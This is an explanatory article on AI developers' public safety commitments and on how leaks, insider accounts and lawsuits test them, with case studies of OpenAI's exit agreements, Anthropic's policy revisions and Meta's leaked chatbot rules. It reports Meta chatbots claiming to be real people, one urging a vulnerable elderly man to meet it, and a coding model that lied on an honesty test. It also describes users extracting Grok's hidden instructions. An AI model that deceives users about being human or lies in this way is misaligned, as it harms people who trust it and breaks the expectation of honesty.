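# Which AI safety commitments leaks expose and which they rarely reach

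## Safety commitments and the kinds of leak that can test them

AI safety commitments are public promises that AI developers make about how they will build, test, protect and use their models. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A promise counts as a commitment only if it is specific enough that the developer can keep or break it. Outsiders can seldom check whether a developer has kept a commitment, because the evidence, such as test results, security arrangements and staff contracts, mostly stays inside the company. Leaks, in which internal information reaches the public without the developer's permission, have become one unplanned way of checking.

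### Where the promises come from

In 2023 leading companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. They promised to red-team all major public releases of new models, which means having testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than the company's best at the time. The companies intended all the commitments to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. State laws are now in force, so a developer could argue that some of the commitments have lapsed.

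In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI, signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework describing which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. A company's approach may "evolve", provided that the company explains the change in public.

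By December 2025, twelve companies had published AI safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that eleven include provisions for securing model weights, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

California has since made part of this a legal duty. Its SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Mayer Brown, 2025). The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the internal use of models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, and California's Attorney General can seek penalties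 of up to $1 million for a violation.

New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish and follow a framework, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to another law firm, Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and the state opened its registration portal for developers on 10 November. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says a comparable Illinois law starts in 2027.

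The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies to companies that choose to sign it. Signatories commit, among other things, to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Code supports the EU's AI Act, whose original timetable allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

These laws are stronger on publication than on checking. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies power to verify it. California has also legislated for accredited auditors. But *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) noted in mid-November that developers do not have to undergo an audit. State agencies were due to make recommendations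 on compulsory verification that month.

### Seven kinds of commitment

Across all these documents the promises fall into seven kinds, according to what they govern.

| Kind | What it governs | One real promise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content rules | What a model may produce for users | To work on "protecting children", among other general aims | White House, 2023 |
| Employment terms | What staff and former staff may disclose or criticise | To impose no non-disparagement duty that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) |
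| Contracts | Terms with customers, partners and investors | To have a designated officer review major contracts for consistency with the safety policy | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Resources | Staff, money and computing power for safety | To assign "sufficient resources" to carrying out the framework | UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024 |
| Weight security | Protection of the model from theft | To limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it | White House, 2023 |
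| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, run to decide what safeguards it needs | To assess a model's risks before deploying it | UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024 |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own use of a model, often before release | To publish a risk discussion within 30 days of finding that an internally used model poses significant risks beyond those of public models | Anthropic, 2026 |

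Some of these promises are far more specific than others. There is little room to dispute whether Anthropic met a 30-day deadline once the period has begun, although Anthropic itself decides when it begins. Promises like "sufficient resources" and "protecting children" leave nearly everything open to interpretation, so a leak can test them only where a developer has said something more exact elsewhere.

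Safety commitments also differ in legal force. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework covering evaluations, the security of model weights and internal deployment. METR lists nine elements common to the published frameworks, and none of them is employment terms or commercial contracts, though Anthropic's policy deals with both. A developer that broke a promise about its contracts might therefore not have broken any law on frontier AI.

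### Four routes by which information gets out

When an internal document leaks, other people can read the text itself and try to authenticate it. The document shows the exact wording and often the date, although a draft may differ from what the company later did.

In an insider account, people describe what they saw, usually anonymously, while the document stays unpublished. Readers depend on the witness's memory and motives, and on a journalist's judgment of both. But a witness can supply what a document often lacks, such as why managers made a decision or whether anyone followed a written rule.

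Accidental exposure happens when a technical or human mistake makes internal files public. Because no one chose the files to make a point, they are less likely to be a slanted selection. But the files exposed depend on which systems fail, and that may have little to do with which commitments matter.

Extraction means getting a model to reveal the instructions or principles its developer gave it. It can expose content rules but little else, because a model cannot recite a contract or security audit it never received. Models also produce plausible but false text, so extracted text needs confirmation from repeated attempts or from the developer.

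Some other disclosures resemble leaks but provide different evidence. In court disclosure, the law compels a company to hand over documents relevant to the lawsuit. A resignation statement comes from a named person and often consists of judgments about the company; any new internal facts in it count as an insider account. In an authorised audit, the developer grants access and agrees the terms of publication. Anthropic's policy, for example, provides for outside reviewers to read its risk reports with minimal redactions and publish their criticism, without revealing confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

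Developers also sometimes report their own lapses. Anthropic's (2026) web page on the history of its policy still includes an October 2024 admission that the company completed a round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. These broken evaluation promises became public without a leak, but the company chose what to include and judged for itself that the risk had been minimal.

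### What a leak needs before it can test a commitment

A leak can test a safety commitment only if the commitment is specific enough to break, the leak reveals an internal fact that bears on it, and there is evidence that the commitment was in force when that fact occurred. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies, describes three disputes that illustrate the first two requirements. All three arose from public documents alone.

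In August 2025 xAI published a framework in which it committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Even when a commitment includes a numerical limit and the relevant result is public, the developer can still dispute which models the limit covers.

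OpenAI's case was a dispute over wording. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI called the framework ambiguous and said it required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. A leaked memo could show how OpenAI's own staff had interpreted the requirement before the release, which would be strong evidence of good or bad faith but would not make the wording clearer.

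In Google's case, outsiders lacked internal evidence of which model was running. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further evaluations. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, Gallagher inferred that the new mode had been running on an unannounced model. The inference is reasonable but unconfirmed. A dated internal test log would settle the question, and a leak is one of the few ways such a log could become public.

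A leak has to be matched to the commitment in force at the time, and this requirement is the easiest to overlook because developers rewrite their frameworks. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard, the set of protections it requires for models above a certain level of danger. The footnote had excluded from the standard only highly sophisticated insiders working under the control of a state, and the amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Suppose a memo leaked in which staff admitted that a sophisticated employee acting alone could copy the weights. If the memo were undated, it couldn't show whether Anthropic had complied, because the admission would contradict the standard as worded on 13 May but not as worded on 15 May.

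### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

A developer can also withdraw a promise altogether. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that when Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Even then, the clause was weaker than its reputation. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training.

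Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest protections by itself. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack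 relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure.

Two conditional promises to delay remain. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. Anthropic must then delay until it matches their protections. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

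This changes what a leak would have to contain to show a breach. Under the old policy, a memo would have been enough if it showed that a model had crossed a threshold, that the protections were not ready and that training continued. Under version 3.0, the memo would also have to reveal what Anthropic believed about its competitors, a subject on which the company says it will often have to rely on its best judgment. Other promises became easier to test. For example, Anthropic now commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, which anyone can check without a leak.

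People disagree about whether the revision was itself a breach. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document and announced the change openly, which is consistent with the wording of the Seoul text. The critics still have a point, because a promise to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and that is when Anthropic withdrew it. Anthropic has since revised the policy in version 3.1, in April 2026, which made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and in version 3.3, in May, which changed its approach to risk updates between reports, the area that includes the 30-day promise in the table.

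California's SB 53 does not require companies to keep their older promises either. Anthropic complies with the law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and lacking binding protections. A leak showing that Anthropic had departed from the voluntary policy would not, by itself, show that it had broken the law.

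### A hypothesis about which promises leak

One hypothesis is that whether a breach leaks depends largely on the kind of promise broken. On this view, breaches of promises about content rules, employment terms and contracts leak, while breaches of those about weight security, test results and internal use do not. Promises about resources don't clearly fit either group.

A leak that met all the requirements above and exposed a broken promise about weights, tests or internal use would be direct evidence against the hypothesis. Several such leaks from different developers would refute it. The hypothesis would also be weaker if, for example, employment or contract terms that broke a promise had stayed hidden for years until a court forced their disclosure. It could also hold for documents but not for insider accounts, since a person can describe a rushed test or a contested release without copying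 a file. In that case, only a narrower claim about leaked text would hold.

Anthropic has promised to share its full, unredacted risk reports with its regular-clearance staff. So at Anthropic, at least, the reason test results stay secret cannot be that too few people know them.

An absence of leaks about weight security would not confirm the hypothesis. Developers may have kept their promises, or they may have broken them in ways that were unlikely to leak. Telling these apart requires separate evidence of what happened inside the company, such as an audit, a court record or the developer's own admission.

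## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

The exit documents OpenAI gave departing staff until May 2024 are the clearest case of leaked employment terms at an AI developer. Staff had to choose between keeping equity they had already earned and staying free to criticise the company. The news site Vox published the documents, with executives' signatures, four days after chief executive Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity.

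### What the papers required

AI start-ups pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that employees earn in instalments. Once earned, or "vested", it normally belongs to the employee for good. At OpenAI it could be worth a lot. A sale of employees' stakes in February 2024 valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

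Under a letter in the exit papers, departing employees had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep their vested equity. A release of claims normally gives up the right to sue, but Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI's also barred people from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

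Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances* (2024) reports Vox's finding that some people had a week to sign rather than 60 days, and that OpenAI resisted when at least two of them asked for more time. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

One employee declined to sign and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, saying he might keep his equity but be unable to sell it, according to Vox's reporting quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Because OpenAI was a private company, staff could generally sell only in rounds the company organised, so someone shut out of those rounds could not turn their equity into money.

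### From the first report to the signatures

Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, left OpenAI without signing the exit agreement, so its secrecy clause did not bind him. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin organisation that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, he put about $2 million of equity at risk, 85% of his family's net worth. He said publicly that he had given up the money to stay free to speak.

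Piper's first report appeared on 17 May 2024, days after the leaders of OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI resigned. She described the exit agreement, which she had seen. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

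On Saturday Altman acknowledged on X that the exit papers had included a provision about cancelling equity. He repeated that OpenAI had never used it, apologised, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said the company had been correcting its paperwork for about a month. In an internal message that also leaked, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the language dated from 2019 and took the blame for how long it had lasted.

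Vox published the documents themselves on 22 May. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then OpenAI's vice president of people, had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held OpenAI's equity. Those papers gave OpenAI broad power to take back former employees' equity or stop them from selling it.

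### What the signatures could prove

Thirteen months before his apology, Altman signed a document that gave OpenAI power over vested equity. Anyone could compare its text and date with his statement without having to trust Piper's sources. This made the signature much harder to dismiss than an unnamed former employee's claim to Vox that he knew about the provision would have been, since he could have denied such a claim and left readers with little to go on.

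Altman's signature on the incorporation papers did not establish that he had read them closely, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers give them. The papers also only created the power to take back vested equity, whereas Altman's denial was about the exit papers and the threats that staff received. He could have known about the power without knowing that people in his company were using it to keep staff silent. That reading is possible, though rather generous, because taking back vested equity is unusual enough that a lawyer would be expected to point it out. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

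The case against Kwon and Lightcap is stronger, because their names were on the exit papers. Lightcap's signature appeared on papers dated as late as 29 April 2024. By Kwon's account, someone at OpenAI had probably noticed the problem by then, so the company seems to have kept issuing the old terms after it knew they were wrong. Bloomberg reported that Kwon and Lightcap joined Altman in answering employees' questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on the day Vox published the documents.

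Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later stated in a declaration for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit terms and how far he was involved (Fortune, 2025). The accusation carries more weight than an anonymous quotation because Markov made it under his own name in a court filing. But he was by then working at Anthropic, a competitor. The judge refused to admit the brief that his declaration supported because its factual assertions did not help with the legal questions then before the court, so the refusal does not settle whether he was right.

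### OpenAI's response

In his post on Saturday 18 May, Altman invited worried former employees to contact him individually. By the evening of 22 May, after the documents came out, OpenAI had told Vox it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed. The next day it wrote to former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI maintained that it had been making changes since before Vox's first report, and it may have been, but the general release came only after the documents were public.

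Quartz quotes OpenAI's statement that it would release former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg accordingly reported that a "majority" of past employees were free. People usually have to negotiate mutual terms, so those still bound may include some of the most senior former employees. OpenAI also did not promise that week to let everyone take part in future sales of equity. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

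The published documents don't contradict OpenAI's claim that it never took back anyone's equity. It may never have needed to, because most people signed. On 24 May, the day after OpenAI sent its letters of release, Jacob Hilton, who had left more than a year earlier, wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (Fortune, 2024).

### Silence without a broken framework

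The exit agreements broke no safety framework. The Seoul commitments, which OpenAI signed in the same month, covered dangerous capabilities and risk thresholds, not the terms of severance agreements. The exit agreements were hard to reconcile with OpenAI's professed openness to outside scrutiny, but that promise was too general for a document to prove that OpenAI had broken it.

The exit agreements also affected OpenAI's other commitments, because they limited who could report a breach. Suppose a researcher had left OpenAI in 2022 knowing that the company had skipped a safety test. Saying so publicly would have counted as criticising the company, and could have cost the researcher millions of dollars. Employees who were still there had reason to expect the same choice when they left. Because the agreements were secret, outsiders had no reason to suspect that former employees might be silent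 because they had signed one, rather than because they were content. An absence of complaints from former employees in those years is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promises.

The timing also matters for the hypothesis that employment terms tend to leak, because these terms leaked in full but only after about five years. Departing employees routinely received the papers, so many copies must have been in private hands. They stayed there because the terms penalized disclosure. A promise about employment can therefore stay hidden for a long time if the people best placed to reveal it would be penalized for doing so.

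### Anthropic's severance agreements

In July 2024 it came out that Anthropic had also asked some departing staff not to criticise it. Cofounder Sam McCandlish publicly acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI's reversal. Anthropic promised not to enforce existing terms against anyone who raised safety concerns, as AIWI also records.

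Less money was at stake at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Someone who turns down a severance agreement typically forgoes some weeks' or months' salary and keeps what they have already earned. The secrecy was similar. McCandlish said people were free to disclose that they had signed, and regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about this. A former employee replied that theirs had been clear, and had explicitly forbidden them to discuss its existence or its terms. Anthropic had since fully released this person from the agreement. The company then clarified that it did not deny having offered confidential non-disparagement agreements. It said that everyone was now free to say they had signed one, although Anthropic would keep honouring its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements.

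No agreement appeared in public during this exchange, so outsiders could not read the clause and judge whether "unclear" was a fair description. An insider account and a partial concession from the company were enough to establish that secret terms had existed, but not how many people had signed them or how the wording varied. OpenAI's published papers had at least answered the question of wording.

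### Exit terms and whistleblowing policies in 2026

Anthropic has since written limits on exit terms into its safety framework. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 protects people who raise safety concerns and leaves them free to disclose that a non-disparagement clause exists. Anthropic also commits to letting staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, investigating the reports, and protecting those who make them from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, including unsubstantiated ones.

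The detailed rules are in a separate document on noncompliance and retaliation. Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy as late as November 2025, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI developers. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Anthropic has since published its rules, and in March 2026 it posted a revision that it says added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. AIWI points out that the document covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public when AIWI reviewed the document.

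OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* earlier, in 2024. That version treated AI safety as one category of misconduct, covering violations of laws, regulations or company policies. The January 2026 version puts safety concerns under their own heading, apart from misconduct, and gives them a separate procedure, which suggests that employees no longer need to point to a broken rule. The policy also has sections on reporting to outside bodies and on retaliation. AIWI nevertheless advises people with serious concerns to consult an independent lawyer before escalating them, and not to rely on a company's commitments alone.

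When OpenAI released that version, AIWI noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies. After AIWI campaigned in 2025 for developers to publish their policies, one developer, which The Information does not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

Whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy is a poor guide to the policy's quality. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), Google had the highest average score despite getting 2 out of 10 for making its policy accessible. OpenAI got 10 for accessibility but 3 for the range of people it protected, a measure that includes former employees. The scores predate the 2026 changes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

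| Developer | Known exit terms on criticism | Public whistleblowing policy, 2026 | Average quality score, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Non-disparagement clauses removed from standard papers in 2024; mutual ones exempt from the release | Yes | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | Any clause must allow safety concerns and disclosure of the clause | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework | 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Not public | No, according to AIWI | 4.9 |
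| Meta | Not public | No, according to AIWI | 2.2 |
| xAI | Not public | No, according to AIWI | 1.0 |

Meta's entry is less certain than the others, because the Future of Life Institute gave Meta 8 out of 10 for accessibility. The two organisations may have judged different documents.

A whistleblowing policy describes how a company says it will treat people who speak up, while an exit agreement binds them after they leave, and outsiders still rarely see one. But a leaked agreement would now be easier to judge than OpenAI's was in 2024. If Anthropic issued a severance letter today that forbade the recipient to mention its non-disparagement clause, the letter alone would show a breach of Anthropic's safety framework. If OpenAI put a non-disparagement clause in a new standard exit agreement, it would break the promise it made in May 2024. A leaked agreement from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI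 would reveal the terms, but there may be no public promise to compare them with.

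## Meta's rules for its chatbots, 2025

Meta's exit terms are still private, but some of its chatbot rules became public in August 2025, when Reuters reported on an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document set out which answers staff and contractors should accept from Meta's AI products. It allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed that permission only after Reuters asked about it.

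### What the standards allowed

The standards covered Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Many of those chatbots are "characters", with a name and a personality, that people message as they would a friend. According to the document, which ran to more than 200 pages, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the Pulitzer Prizes' page for the pair's 2026 prize, reprints Horwitz's two articles about the document.

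The standards used "acceptable" in a narrow sense. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz explained that staff and contract trainers consulted the document to judge how a chatbot had answered a given prompt. An acceptable answer was one that Meta would not adjust the model to prevent, even if the answer was poor. Horwitz described the standards as an operational document that Meta was using to train the model, not a loose set of thoughts about possible guidelines.

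The rules on children caused most of the outcry. They let a chatbot have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and compliment a child's looks. One worked example involved an eight-year-old, although Meta's chatbots are meant for people aged 13 and over. However, *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* notes that a chatbot could not describe sexual actions to a child during role-play. It also could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

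The standards barred chatbots from giving definitive medical advice in phrases such as "I recommend", but let them make false medical claims. One answer listed as acceptable presented healing crystals as a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer. The document described this answer as obviously wrong but allowed it because no Meta policy required information to be accurate.

The rules on race banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of a protected characteristic. Under this exception, a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The standards also placed no restriction on a chatbot telling users it was a real person or suggesting that they meet.

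### Meta's reply and the Senate's questions

Meta spokesman Andy Stone confirmed the document was authentic. He said the passages on children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited content that sexualises children, and that Meta had removed them. Meta left in place other passages Reuters had raised, including those that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults. It declined to provide the revised version, so the public could not read the rule that replaced the withdrawn one.

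The standards stated the permission as a general rule, with sample dialogue and written reasons for accepting the answers. It didn't rest on one careless example that someone approving 200 pages might have missed.

A leaked policy seldom comes with its history, and two senators tried to obtain the history of Meta's. The day after the articles appeared, Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) demanded every draft and final version of the standards by 19 September. He also asked for enforcement manuals, red-team reports, incident logs and documents showing who decided to change the rules, when and why.

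In September the Democratic senator Edward Markey also wrote to Meta. Markey (2025) asked how examples got into the document and whether Meta's red-teamers used it. He also repeated his 2023 request that Meta keep minors away from its chatbots altogether.

Meta missed Hawley's deadline, citing a technical issue, and then began handing over documents, according to Fox News. By then the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was also investigating how Meta, OpenAI, Google and other chatbot makers protected children.

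### Permission, behaviour and enforcement

The standards are strong evidence of what Meta permitted but much weaker evidence of what its chatbots did, because a model can give answers that the rules forbid and may never give some that they allow.

Evidence of how Meta's chatbots behaved came from people who used them. In April 2025, four months before the standards leaked, the Wall Street Journal found the chatbots engaging in sexual role-play with users of all ages. Horwitz also registered an account to a fictitious 14-year-old to see how the chatbots treated a minor, according to Mahoning Matters.

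The second article reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes is about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mental faculties had declined after a stroke. In March 2025 he set out to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta character that had repeatedly told him it was real and had given him an address in New York. He fell on the way and died three days later. His family gave Reuters the transcript. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found that the same character was still proposing dates.

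The standards make it less likely that the transcript recorded a malfunction, because they gave trainers no reason to correct a chatbot for claiming to be human or inviting someone to its "apartment".

It takes systematic testing, rather than a few conversations, to establish how often chatbots misbehave. Meta had done some, and the results came out in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company over harm to children. New York University's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, a professor there and an expert witness in the case, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time. The 67% figure was for scenarios involving child sexual exploitation, in a report dated 6 June 2025. On suicide and self-harm, the system failed about 55% of the time.

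Meta said it had halted the product's release because of these results. If so, the figures describe a chatbot that the public never used, and they are evidence that a safety test worked. The figures also depend on the rules the testers applied, so Markey's question about red-teaming was a good one. If the testers used the August standards, they could have passed a romantic reply to a child in June that they would have failed a few months later.

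Enforcement is even harder to judge from a rulebook, because it depends on which answers trainers corrected, what the automatic filters blocked and how Meta treated users whose age it did not know. Stone acknowledged to Reuters that Meta had inconsistently enforced its ban on such conversations with minors. But a trainer who followed the standards would have had no ban to enforce. Either the standards contradicted a stricter Meta policy, or the ban was not in force for the people training the model. The documents Hawley requested could help settle which is true.

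None of this breached Meta's safety framework, published in February 2025, which covered catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not how chatbots talk to children. Meta had also signed the White House commitments, but their aim of "protecting children" was too vague to test. The chatbot rules conflicted most clearly with the stricter policies that Stone cited in Meta's defence.

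### The contractors' new guidelines

In late September 2025, Business Insider obtained a second leaked document, the guidelines that Meta's contractors were then using to train its chatbots, and published an excerpt, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*. Chatbots now had to refuse any sexual role-play involving minors, and any role-play that portrayed a character under 18. They could still discuss child exploitation in an academic or preventive way, for instance by explaining in general terms how grooming works. Stone told Business Insider that the guidelines reflected Meta's policy and that the company had other safeguards.

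This leak provided roughly what Meta had refused to give Reuters in August. Anyone could now compare the old rule with the new one and confirm that Meta had changed its written instructions. The guidelines could not show whether the chatbots' behavior had changed as much.

Rules of this kind have to reach many people, which makes a leak more likely. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Meta hired some of its reviewers through outside platforms, including Alignerr and Scale AI's Outlier. Four of these contract workers had already spoken to Business Insider that summer about a different problem, the amount of personal information reviewers could see in users' conversations with Meta's chatbots.

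### What the New Mexico case added

Meta later changed the product as well as the rules. In October 2025 it announced controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' chats with AI characters or block particular characters. Fortune (2025) reported that parents would get "insights" into what their children discussed but would not be able to read the chats. According to Fine Day Radio, Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, although they could still use the assistant. The suspension also covered people who said they were adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers.

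A few days later, a court filing showed that Meta employees had asked for parental controls in early 2024. New Mexico's attorney general had obtained internal emails and messages through court disclosure. LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* quotes a March 2024 message in which an employee said colleagues had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off. The generative AI group's leaders had refused and attributed the decision to Zuckerberg.

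The messages are also evidence against Meta's claim that the permission in the standards was a mistake, at least for teenagers. In March 2024 staff wrote that colleagues were working on romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, questioned whether Meta wanted its companions to become known for sexual interactions with teenagers. The example involving an eight-year-old may still have been an error, since the messages concern teenagers and characters portrayed as minors, and nobody approves anything like that example in the messages quoted.

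Zuckerberg's role is less certain because he wrote none of the messages cited. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". According to another message from that month, he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. Stone pointed to those instructions in Meta's defence and accused the attorney general of cherry-picking. Two current or former employees had separately told Reuters that Zuckerberg scolded product managers for being too cautious about companions. Their account fits the meeting summary, though both are second-hand.

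The Meta case fits well with the hypothesis that content rules leak while test results do not. Two sets of written rules leaked within about six weeks of each other, but the red-team results and the internal argument over romance for teenagers came out only through a lawsuit.

New Mexico eventually won $942 million from Meta. Of this, $375 million was a penalty imposed after a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law, and $567 million was for young people's mental health. The judgment covered Meta's platforms as a whole. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) lists age verification, time limits and protections against sexual extortion among the reforms, but no rules specific to chatbots.

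In August 2026 Meta settled with 52 other attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes terms that likewise concern social media, including night-time access and daily limits. Unlike the chatbot case, the settlement provides for an independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of online platforms, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. The public might then not find out whether Meta was enforcing its promises, even if the auditor did.

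### Extracting rules from Grok and Claude

Some content rules can leak without an insider because they are in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before a conversation, usually hidden from the user. Users can often get the model to repeat them.

In February 2025, users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, who spread the most misinformation, and got it to display its instructions. They included an order to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Other users could repeat the experiment, but the strongest confirmation came from xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, who wrote on X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that xAI had removed it. He also said xAI deliberately left its system prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

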